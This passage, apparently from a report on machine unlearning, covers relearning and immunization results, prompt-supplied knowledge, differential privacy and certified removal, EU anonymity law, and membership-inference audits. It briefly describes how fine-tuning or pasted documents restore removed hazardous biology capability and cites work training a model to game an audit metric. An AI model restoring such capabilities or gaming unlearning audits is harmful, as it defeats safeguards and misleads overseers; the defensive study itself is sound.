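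A small gain is therefore evidence of lost capability only if the tester also reports the accuracy before unlearning and the model's performance on unrelated work. A collapse in general performance may also be temporary. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, one method left the smaller model with a general score of 0.20. Training it on retained biographies raised that score to 0.60 and its extraction strength from 0.086 to 0.284, so someone who repaired the model for an innocent purpose would have unintentionally brought back part of the forgotten text.

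The most favourable recent result comes from model immunization, which prepares a model before release so that harmful training makes slow progress. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) adjust the parameters so that the loss on harmful material is almost flat around them. The gradient there is small, so each training step changes the parameters only slightly.

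They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters and WMDP's biology questions. After ordinary unlearning, the model answered 26 per cent correctly, close to chance. Three passes through the relearning material brought it back to 51 per cent. With immunization added, it stayed at 26 per cent. In a second test, 60 relearning examples brought the ordinary unlearned model to 63 per cent and the immunized one to 36 per cent.

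Sixty examples and three passes are a very small budget, and Nguyen and colleagues tested a larger one in another experiment. They trained an immunized model on harmful instructions and measured the share of its responses that a moderation program flagged as harmful. After 5 passes, this share was 1 per cent, against 13 and 43 per cent for two earlier defences. It rose to 27 per cent after 20 passes and 53 per cent after 100, when the earlier defences were at about 55. Higher learning rates had a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful training but does not prevent it. A company could use the method to support a certificate that covers an actor with 60 examples and a few hours, provided the company had tried a range of learning rates within that budget.

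### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An actor may not need to train the model to restore a lost capability. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and that even exact unlearning does not prevent this. Suppose a developer trained a model without any text about chess. A user could paste in the rules and ask whether a move is legal, and a capable model would probably answer correctly. It would be using its general ability to read, apply rules and draw conclusions, which the developer had good reason to keep.

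The same holds if the user supplies only part of the knowledge. A model that has lost a conclusion but can still reason may reach it again from a few facts. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those facts too or weaken the model's reasoning, and either change would make the model worse for ordinary users.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models for this weakness. They wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, although the subject had been filtered out of their training data. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But when they trained the models further and also supplied the abstracts, all the protections failed.

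How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without a model, so the model's help may be limited. This argument is most convincing when the document states the answer plainly, as their abstracts did. But a student who does not understand a long technical paper may gain a great deal from an explanation, and the model needs no hazardous knowledge of its own to give one.

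The official therefore needs a list of resources that covers not only computers but also which documents the actor has, whether the model can search the web, and which other models are available. If the company tested its model only on questions without supporting documents, it can certify only that case. A company that runs the model on its own servers can certify more if it blocks prompts that contain hazardous documents or gives only trusted users access to a library of them. Once it releases the parameters, it cannot control what people put in the prompt.

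## Certifying that released material reveals little

A patient can want to keep her diagnosis from strangers without asking anyone to destroy her file. Her doctors need the file, and the law may require the hospital to keep it for years. An information target suits her because it limits what released material reveals while letting the original lawfully survive, just as a statistics office publishes tables and keeps the census forms.

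The promise still depends on the security of the original data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft written for NIST (Near and Darais, 2023), warns that a breach of the raw data nullifies any differential privacy guarantee for that data. The final version appeared under the same title in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two imaginary training runs that differ only in whether they use the patient's data. If both runs are almost equally likely to produce any given result, an observer of the result can learn little from her data in particular. With D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S for any set of possible models, the definition is

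Pr[Train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. S might be the set of all models that output her diagnosis when someone types in her address.

The parameter ε sets the largest factor by which one person's data may change a probability. That factor, e^ε, is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. Developers usually keep ε small by capping how far any record can move the model's parameters and then adding random noise. More noise strengthens privacy but makes the model less accurate.

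The original definition, from 2006, has no δ. Later versions add δ, a small allowance for results that break the e^ε limit, but a δ that is too large can permit serious disclosures. Suppose a company publishes each of its 1,000 files in full with a probability of one in 1,000. This procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, although on average it publishes one whole file. δ should therefore be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

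To see what ε means for the patient, suppose that all 1,000 files came from a diabetes clinic. Anyone who learns that the company trained on her file then also learns her diagnosis. A stranger puts the chance at 10 per cent before he sees the model. If δ is zero, her file can change his odds by at most a factor of e^ε:

odds after ≤ e^ε · odds before

With ε = 0.1, his estimate stays between 9.1 and 10.9 per cent, which would satisfy a certificate that allows a gain of one percentage point. With ε = 1 it could fall to 4 per cent or rise to 23, and with ε = 8 it could exceed 99 per cent.

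This limit covers only what her own file contributes. Near and Darais imagine statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone who sees them can conclude that a particular Joe probably likes the drink, whether or not he was in the data. Someone could likewise infer the patient's diagnosis from a model trained on similar patients' records, without any breach of differential privacy. A certificate can promise that her file adds little to what people can learn about her, but the model may still reveal a lot about her, and she may not care whether her own file was the source.

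### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, considered a company that has already trained on a record x and then adjusts the model to delete it. They compare the adjusted model with one retrained without x:

Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), D, x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D without x) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must again hold in both directions. Differential privacy limits what released material reveals about any one record, and it covers every record before anyone asks for a deletion. Certified removal covers only the deleted record, and it limits how much the model can differ from one retrained from scratch without that record.

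A nearest-neighbour classifier allows exact removal but is not differentially private. It stores its training records and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. Deleting a record has exactly the same result as retraining without it, so Guo and colleagues note that removal is trivial, with ε = 0. But the classifier still holds the other 999 records.

A company that trained with differential privacy, however, already meets the definition of certified removal, because its model differs little from one trained without x. The company could truthfully issue a certificate of removal to the man who wants his hospital file deleted without having done anything in response to his request. This is a good reason not to use such a certificate for a copy target.

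Certificates that use the same ε can also differ in what they compare. In Guo and colleagues' definition, S is a set of whole models, so the limit applies even to someone who downloads the parameters. Mercuri and colleagues restate the definition for a model's answer to a single input, which gives no direct limit for someone who combines 1,000 answers. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a definition that allows any reference procedure run on the retain set in place of ordinary retraining, so the issuer has to name the procedure.

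None of these versions limits what someone can learn by comparing the new model with a saved copy of the old one. Differential privacy does if the company trained both models with it, because the limits add up. Two releases with ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2.

### How a removal proof works

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of a case by a weight and add up the results. The developer adds a random term to the loss during the original training. When a deletion request arrives, the developer uses a formula to estimate in one step what the weights would have been without the record.

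The estimate is slightly wrong, and even a tiny error can reveal the deletion. Suppose only one patient's file mentions a certain rare syndrome. In an ordinary linear model, retraining without that file would give the syndrome a weight of exactly zero, so a leftover weight of 0.0001 would show that the file had been there. Guo and colleagues therefore do not accept that two sets of parameters are close as proof of removal. In their method, the random term hides the error. Errors accumulate over successive deletions, and the developer must retrain from scratch once their total could exceed what the random term can hide.

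They tested this on a million scene images, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The classifier could handle over 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, and each deletion took less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining. The method lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent.

Unusual records use up the error allowance fastest. When Guo and colleagues ranked handwritten digits by their influence on the model, the oddly shaped ones ranked highest. Removing the record of a patient with a rare disease might likewise use up much of the allowance. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed that an attacker can exploit this by submitting slightly altered records and then requesting their deletion, which forces the company to retrain more often. The guarantee still holds, but unlearning may no longer save any computation.

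### What a bound means for an auditor

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company trained a model on the patient's file. Her test sorts models into "trained on the file" and "not trained on the file". Let S be the set of models that the test labels as trained. The probability that a model trained on the file lands in S is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability that a model trained without it lands there is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

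TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of models not trained on the file can catch at most 2.718 × 5, or 13.6 per cent, of those that were, even with unlimited computing power. The same formula applies to certified removal, but there the auditor is trying to tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of about 14,900 per cent, which excludes nothing. Applying the definition in the opposite direction gives a second limit:

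TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε

For ε = 8 and 5 per cent false positives, this limit is 99.97 per cent. The table shows the lower of the two limits for several values of ε, with δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate with 5% false positives | Highest detection rate with one false positive in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% | 0.0011% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% | 0.0027% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 0.02% |
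| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 3% |

The last column applies to a blackmailer who wants to be nearly certain before he acts. Even with ε = 8, he could be that certain about at most 3 per cent of the people whose files the company used. The same bound puts almost no limit on ordinary detection.

A weak bound doesn't show that a model leaks, because real attacks may be much less effective than the best possible one. According to Near and Darais, the current consensus is that ε up to 1 is conservative and gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but experiments show that values near 20 do not always protect people in practice, though they may in some situations.

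Testing also cannot strengthen a weak bound. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that calculates a value the true ε very probably exceeds, so it can refute a company's claim that ε is 1 but cannot confirm it.

The auditor also needs to know the unit that ε protects. If the unit is one document and the patient appears in 12 documents, her protection is weaker than the stated ε would provide for a single document. Repeated use of the data can also weaken protection. Ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. A programming mistake can void the guarantee even when the proof is correct. Near and Darais compare the difficulty of writing such software to that of writing cryptography software, and they recommend using existing libraries.

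NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. No positive ε supports such an absolute guarantee. Near and Darais hope that their guidelines will lead to a standard with prescribed settings, and to a certification process that people can rely on without understanding the mathematics.

### Why few proofs cover large language models

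Guo and colleagues' proof requires a linear model, a limit on the size of each record's features, noise in the original training and a convex loss. With the penalty they add on large weights, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deleting a record moves that point a little, and the formula estimates its new position.

The loss of a large language model is more like a mountain range. If the company had left out one file, training might have ended in a different valley, and a calculation around the present parameters cannot determine which one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not support such losses. *SoK* (2026) similarly concludes that the whole family of methods that rely on convexity scales poorly to deep networks. The main remaining challenge for *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) is to verify whether its assumptions hold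 for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

A company can avoid the problem by certifying only part of a system. Guo and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text, to turn film reviews into lists of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers to recognise favourable reviews. They could certify the deletion of a review from the classifier, but the certificate would not cover anything RoBERTa had learned in its own training.

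A few recent methods do not require convexity. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one in which the developer first shrinks the parameters if their overall size exceeds a limit, then trains further on the retain set, capping each step and adding noise. Any two models within the size limit are at most twice that limit apart, so enough noise can hide which one the developer started from.

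Hiding the difference can take a great deal of noise when the model is large. As a rough example, suppose a developer tried to hide it in a single step for a model with 8 billion parameters, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. By the standard formula, the noise in each parameter would be almost ten times the size limit for the whole model, and the total noise would be over 800,000 times as large as the model it was added to. Spreading the noise over many training steps lets the model recover, but the more it has to recover, the less the developer saves compared with retraining.

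Differential privacy does not itself require a convex loss, because capping and noise limit each record's influence whatever the loss. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Its guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences. Google said that models trained this way perform about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

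The company in the hospital example cannot add this protection afterwards. It would have to fine-tune the base model on the documents again, this time with differential privacy, and the guarantee would still not cover pretraining.

### When a model is anonymous under European law

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, which does not relate to an identifiable person. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that such a model is not always anonymous and that national authorities must decide case by case.

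A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could directly extract personal data about the people in the training data, including by statistical methods. The likelihood that a user obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or by another person.

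The EDPB holds that a model's parameters can retain information from the training data in mathematical form, so a model is not anonymous merely because it consists of numbers. The purpose of some models rules out anonymity, as with a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

Earlier European guidance on anonymised datasets called for either a full analysis of the risk of identification or a check of three criteria: singling a person out, linking records and inferring information, according to EDPB webinar slides (2025). Near and Darais recount a case of linking from 1997, when Latanya Sweeney matched the gender, postcode and birth date in supposedly anonymous medical records to a public voter list and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. A model usually contains no separate records to single out or link, so the EDPB emphasises inference, including membership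 inference.

A company that claims anonymity must supply the evidence. The EDPB's non-exhaustive list of acceptable methods includes limiting the personal data collected for training, making those data less identifiable, preventing extraction and showing that the model resists current attacks. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models*, a summary of the opinion, says that the company must keep detailed records of how it selected and prepared the data, how it trained the model and which security controls it used at each phase. It also mentions differential privacy as a measure that authorities should consider. For the hospital documents, the records might include a list of sources, the procedure for removing names, the training settings with any ε and its unit, and reports of attempts to extract patient data.

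A finding of anonymity can be valuable to a company that trained a model unlawfully. If the company later makes the model anonymous and can show that using it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to that use. The unlawful training should then not affect whether the company may use the model. The GDPR would still apply to personal data the company collects from users. Under the definition in the FTC's Everalbum order, by contrast, the company would have to delete even an anonymous model.

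### What EDPS v SRB changed

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the CJEU clarified whose means of identification count. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

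The CJEU held that coded data of this kind are not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no means reasonably likely to identify the writers, the comments might not be personal data in its hands. They remained personal data for the SRB, which could identify the writers. The Court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on what Deloitte could do later. It sent the case back to the EU's General Court.

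The case did not concern AI, but its reasoning suggests that a model could be anonymous for one holder and not for another. The company that trained on the hospital documents may still have the files, and could recognise a patient from a garbled passage in an answer. A clinic that can only send questions to the model may have no realistic way to identify that patient. An information target already allows for this difference through K, the observer's prior knowledge. The ruling probably helps less once the company publishes the parameters, since someone who downloads them may be able to identify a patient.

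In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data so that whether information counts as personal depends on who holds it. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the change would significantly narrow the definition. A certificate that calls a model anonymous should therefore name the holder to whom the claim applies and cite the legal definition in force on the certificate's date.

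### Whether a legal finding and a proven bound can replace each other

It would be convenient if authorities could simply treat any model with ε of 1 or less as anonymous. Companies would know in advance what they had to prove, and authorities would not have to keep up with every new attack. The difficulty is that ε limits a relative change, while the EDPB's tests concern an absolute likelihood. If S contains every model that would disclose the patient's diagnosis in a given series of questions, the definition gives

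chance of disclosure ≤ e^ε · (chance without her file) + δ

Suppose a model trained without her file would disclose the diagnosis once in a million times. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the chance of disclosure is at most 2.7 in a million, which an authority might well call insignificant. If other patients' records already lead the model to the right diagnosis 10 per cent of the time, the same ε allows 27 per cent, so the authority cannot judge the risk from ε alone. Even ε = 8, which looks useless in the auditor's table, keeps the chance of disclosure below 0.3 per cent if the chance without her file is one in a million.

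Certified removal is an even worse substitute for a finding of anonymity. If the company deletes 200 patients' files and keeps 800, even a perfect proof of removal covers only the 200. The model may still reproduce the other 800 files and so fail both of the EDPB's tests.

A finding of anonymity cannot replace a proof either. It depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, and the EDPB describes research on extracting training data as particularly dynamic, so a new attack could make an earlier finding wrong. Differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the company applied it correctly and protects the original files. A finding of anonymity also provides no ε to add to that of the next release, so it cannot show what several versions of a model reveal together.

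The proof is still useful to the authority as evidence. If the unit is everything the company holds about one person, a small ε means that no individual's data made much difference to the model, so the company can concentrate on measuring how likely disclosure would be without those data. The authority would have to decide which observers to consider and how small a likelihood counts as insignificant, and no theorem settles either question.

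## Testing an unlearned model against a retrained one

The company in the hospital example has no ε to offer an authority, because it fine-tuned its language model without differential privacy and few proofs of certified removal extend to such models. If it adjusts the model to forget 200 patients' files, it can support an information claim only by experiment. The usual experiment is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given record was in its training data. When the guesses are no better than chance, developers commonly conclude that the model has forgotten the records.

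Gulati and Wunder checked whether that conclusion is sound by running the test on the retrained models from their experiment with 1,000 records, all passages of text. Those models were not fine-tuned on the 200 passages in the forget set, so they should pass a sound test of forgetting. The base models were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Gulati and Wunder ran everything three times with different seeds, the starting values for a computer's random choices.

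### How a membership score works

A model usually predicts text better, and so has a lower loss on it, after training on that text. But a form letter has a low loss even for a model that has never seen it. Gulati and Wunder therefore divided each record's loss by the base model's loss on the same record:

score(z) = L(θ; z) / L(θ₀; z)

Here z is the record and L is the average loss per token. If the loss on a patient's file was 3.0 before fine-tuning and 2.4 afterwards, the file scores 0.8. A file whose loss did not change scores 1.

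One record's score means little alone, so the tester compares the forget set with a group of records that the model supposedly never saw. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set record scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison record. Suppose two forget-set records score 0.80 and 0.95, and two comparison records score 0.90 and 1.00. The forget-set record scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.25. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the groups. Scores with an AUC near 0 separate them as well as scores with an AUC near 1, so a very low value is no better than a very high one.

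*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats 0.50 as random guessing, as is common, and holds that ideal unlearning makes deleted records indistinguishable from records outside the training data. This assumes that the outside records behave as the deleted ones would if the model had never trained on them.

An AUC is also an average over patients. If two of the 200 deleted files always scored below every comparison file and the other 198 were indistinguishable from the comparison group, the AUC would be 0.495. The company would pass even though two patients were fully exposed. Security researchers therefore also report the share of records a test identifies at a very low false-alarm rate.

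### When a retrained model fails

Gulati and Wunder accepted a comparison group only if the retrained models' average AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55. They took their passages from two existing collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (excerpts from books).

| Comparison group | Retrained Llama | Retrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, original | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, original | 0.122 | 0.257 |
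| BookMIA, matched | Not tested | 0.523 |

Someone relying on the original BookMIA comparison would have concluded that retraining had failed to remove the passages, although the retrained models had never been fine-tuned on them.

The likely cause is how the collection was put together. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, wanted to find out which books developers had used for pretraining. They took 100 excerpts from each of 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized, and 100 from each of 50 books first published in 2023. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from the older books and the comparison group from the new ones. The two groups therefore came from different books, as well as differing in whether the original fine-tuning had included them.

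If the draw was even, the 800 retained excerpts would include about 16 from each older book. A retrained model could learn a novel's characters and style from those 16 and predict a deleted excerpt from the same novel better than an excerpt from a book it had never seen. Gulati and Wunder do not make this argument, but it would explain AUCs so far below 0.5.

They then replaced the comparison group with 300 unused excerpts from the older books. The AUC for the retrained Qwen models rose from 0.257 to 0.523, with no change to the models. This is good evidence that the comparison group was the problem. But they devised the check after seeing the failure and did not run it on Llama, which had the more extreme result.

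*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) had already shown that a simple classifier could tell BookMIA's two groups apart by the words in each excerpt, without consulting any language model. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.914, while the best published membership test on the same collection had reached 0.88. It still reached 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test excerpts. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports similar differences between the groups in most of the newer collections it examined.

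ArxivMIA also has a time gap, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, built it from 1,000 abstracts in a public training collection and 1,000 more recent ones. ArxivMIA may have passed because an abstract reveals less about other abstracts than one page of a novel reveals about the next. Length could also matter, since every BookMIA excerpt that Gulati and Wunder scored filled the 512-token limit, but very few abstracts did. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

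A check before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem either, because the base model's AUC for the original BookMIA groups was about 0.460, inside the accepted range. The groups separated clearly only after the model had trained on the retained excerpts.

In the hospital example, files from the same hospital that the company never used for training would make a suitable comparison group. Using published case reports would repeat the BookMIA mistake, because their style would differ from that of the hospital's files. If the company has already trained on every file it received, it would have to ask for more patients' data to test whether the model had unlearned the first patients' files. Setting some files aside before training is better.

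### Three conditions and four control runs

Even with a good comparison group, an AUC of 0.5 may come from a model that predicts everything badly. Gulati and Wunder therefore required each unlearned model to meet three conditions.

The membership condition is an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. The condition on targeted shift compares the change in loss with the change that retraining causes. For a set of records P,

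shift(P) = [L(unlearned; P) − L(fine-tuned; P)] / [L(retrained; forget set) − L(fine-tuned; forget set)]

The shift must be at least 0.50 for the forget set and between −0.20 and 0.20 for the retain set. Suppose retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 2.0 to 2.5, and unlearning raises it to 2.3. The shift is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which passes. If unlearning also raises the loss on the retain set by 0.2, the shift for that set is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the model fails because unlearning did too much damage to its performance on records it was supposed to keep.

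The utility condition uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Unlearning may raise perplexity by at most 10 per cent on the retained records and at most 10 per cent on a separate set of test records.

Loss can also change when nobody has deleted anything. To measure this, Gulati and Wunder repeated the original fine-tuning on all 1,000 records with new random choices. In another control run, they trained the fine-tuned model further on 200 fresh records, as a company might in routine maintenance. The table gives the average shift in loss on the forget set, scaled so that the shift from retraining is 1.

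| Control run | Records deleted | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning | None | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update | None | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Exact retraining | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact retraining, then a routine update | 200 | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Chance differences between training runs had little effect. However, a routine update that deleted no records moved the ArxivMIA models 13 per cent of the way to the retrained result. A company that reported a shift of 0.13 as partial forgetting might only be reporting the effect of such an update. The update also moved the retrained models, so comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is fair only if both have had the same later training.

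The thresholds are practical choices. Gulati and Wunder fixed them after exploratory work but before the confirmatory runs, and they do not claim that a model with an AUC of 0.54 is statistically equivalent to a retrained one.

### How the approximate methods did

Retraining met every condition with all three seeds on the combination of ArxivMIA and Llama. Gulati and Wunder then tested three approximate methods on the same combination. The first alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The second, negative preference optimization, treats the forget-set records as bad examples but limits how hard it pushes the model away from them. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the fine-tuned model to match the original's outputs on retained records and diverge from them on the forget set. No configuration of any method met every condition.

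The alternating method shows why the conditions have to apply together. At low strength, it changed the model too little. Four of the seven strengths in one series of runs brought the average AUC into the accepted range, but all four wrecked the model, raising average perplexity on retained records to between about 13 times and 49 million times its earlier value. At the upper end, the model was far worse than one that picks tokens at random. A tester who checked only membership would have accepted all four settings.

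On BookMIA with the matched comparison group, an aggressive setting of the same method reached an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the 0.523 from exact retraining. However, the model collapsed with two of the three seeds and failed the utility condition with all three.

Averages over seeds can mislead in the same way. At one strength, the average shift and average perplexity both passed, but only one of the three models met both conditions, and none passed on membership. A company releases one model, so that model has to meet the conditions.

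These results do not show that the three methods always fail. The models were small, the fine-tuning changed only the added parameters, and there were only three seeds. Retraining also took fewer steps than the original fine-tuning, so the shorter training may explain part of the difference between the two models. Because Gulati and Wunder used a single membership score, a stronger attack might find traces even in a model that passed.

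A practical objection is that a company that can retrain could just release the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder answer that the company needs to retrain only a few times to check the test, and can then use the test to judge updates that take less computation for later requests. This works if the later requests resemble the ones the company checked. A test that works for 200 patients chosen at random may fail for 200 patients from one ward, because the retain set would contain fewer files similar to theirs.

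### Finding a few deleted records among many

An auditor who has the model from before and after the deletion can compare the two versions to identify which training records the company deleted, even if those records look just like unseen ones in the new model. This is a risk to the patients if an insider has both versions, but it also lets an auditor check that the company deleted the right files.

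Gulati and Wunder tested this on the retrained models. Their two best detectors separated deleted from retained records almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999. One measured how much each record's loss had changed. The other compared the direction the parameters had moved with the direction that would change the loss on that record.

But their test sets contained many deleted records, and in practice deletions may be rare. Precision is the share of flagged records that the company really deleted. With π for the fraction of records deleted, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate,

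precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a company deletes 10 files and keeps 1,000. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the deleted files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the retained files will flag nine deleted files and ten retained ones. Its precision, the share of flagged files that were actually deleted, is 9/19, or 47 per cent. Gulati and Wunder calculated that the precision of their two best detectors would fall to between 36.5 and 79.3 per cent with one deleted record per 100 retained ones. They projected these figures from the error rates in their experiment and did not measure them in a real system.

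### Comparison groups chosen by lottery

Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid the problem of mismatched groups by choosing the groups at random. In each run, their auditor splits a pool of candidate batches in half. The developer trains on one half and then unlearns it, but never trains on the other. The auditor sees the unlearned model and guesses which half each batch was in, but may abstain on difficult ones. Because the split is random, the two halves don't differ systematically in date, source or style.

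If the auditor guesses correctly much more often than chance over repeated runs, the result gives a lower bound on the true ε. In tests on images and on text by Shakespeare, methods with a proof had very small lower bounds, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without one, including fine-tuning on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60, and a guarantee with an ε that large is practically meaningless. However, the audit needs many rounds of training and unlearning, and it tests a procedure rather than a specific model, so the company would still have to show that it used the same procedure for the model it released.

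Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to membership tests for another reason. An attack learns to tell trained records from unseen ones, but an unlearned record may resemble neither. For example, unlearning may make a patient's file unusually hard for the model to predict. The attack may then classify the file as unseen, although a retrained model's predictions for it would be quite different. Sun and colleagues instead estimate how far the deleted records have moved from the trained group towards the unseen group, with an uncertainty range. Their method takes much less computation because it trains no additional models. It still needs a suitable unseen group, and it models the deleted records as a mixture of the two groups, which fits badly if they resemble neither.

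### Information left inside the model

All the tests so far rely mainly on how well a model predicts text. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examined the internal signals in a model's final layer as it processes a record. They trained one simple classifier on the signals from before unlearning and another on those from after, each to predict whether the record belonged to the forget set. They required the two classifiers to give matching predictions, so that these could draw only on information present in both models. The researchers call this shared information residual knowledge and measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

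They tested five unlearning methods on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using TOFU, the invented biographies that Chen and colleagues also used. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, simply raising the loss on the forget set left 0.41 bits. RMU left the least, 0.08 bits, while a model retrained without the forget set had 0.002. The retrained model's figure is the most useful because it is the same kind of control as retraining in the audit by Gulati and Wunder.

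Ranking unlearning methods by their outputs could give a different order from ranking them by residual knowledge. For a Gemma model, RMU came well behind two other methods on a standard measure of how closely the unlearned model's outputs match a retrained model's, but it left the least residual knowledge of the five methods. Across the models attacked, residual knowledge was also a better predictor than a membership score of how well attempts to recover the forgotten material succeeded.

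The exact figures deserve some caution. In this framework, the information in the original model divides into a part that unlearning erased and a part that remains:

information before unlearning = erased information + residual knowledge

The total should be the same for every method applied to the same original model. But for Llama, the reported parts add up to 0.63 bits for the simplest method and 0.89 for RMU, which suggests that the estimates are rough. The gap between 0.41 and 0.002 is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between 0.08 and another method's 0.14 may not be.

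Goel and colleagues also suggest that residual knowledge near zero could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". Their method does not support this, because it estimates only a minimum. A high value is evidence that information remains, but a low value may mean only that a simple classifier could not find it. RMU did best in their audit, but when Chen and colleagues ran relearning tests on smaller Llama models with the same biographies, they recovered much of what RMU had hidden. The audit also requires access to both models' internal signals, which a regulator might get but a patient would not.

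### Reading a membership score

Someone who receives a certificate that cites an AUC near 0.5 can check the following points.

1. **Comparison group.** The records should come from the same source and period as the deleted ones, and the model should never have trained on them. A simple word-based classifier should be unable to tell the two groups apart.
2. **Retrained control.** The issuer should report the AUC of a retrained model on the same records. If that is far from 0.5, the score cannot support a claim either way.
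3. **Change without deletion.** The report should include a repeated training run and a routine update, so that a reader can see how much the measurements move by themselves.
4. **Condition of the model.** Results on retained and unrelated text should accompany the score and come from the same saved version, which should also be the version on release.
5. **Separate runs.** The issuer should list the result for each seed, since an average may describe a model that does not exist.
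6. **Exposed individuals.** The report should state how many deleted records a test identifies at a very low false-positive rate, and how many comparison records it used. With only 300 of them, nobody can measure a rate of one in 10,000.
7. **Access.** A score from the released model alone does not cover someone who also has the earlier version or can inspect the parameters.
8. **Independence of the test.** The developer should not have tuned the model to the same statistic. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, deliberately train a model to score well on the measure that an audit then uses.

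## How evidence for one promise misleads about another

A membership score can pass all of these checks and still be the wrong evidence for the person who receives it. If the company sends a good score to the man who wants his file deleted, he learns how the model behaves, but not whether the file is still on a backup tape. A reader can mistake evidence about any one of the three certification targets for evidence about either of the other two, which makes six possible errors. In each, the reader skips a fact that they would need to check.

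### Copies gone, so the outputs are safe

CommonCanvas is a model that generates images from written prompts. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. According to Bogen and colleagues, this collection contained no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse images. But given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model still produced a picture that a court might find substantially similar to the original, as US copyright law requires for infringement.

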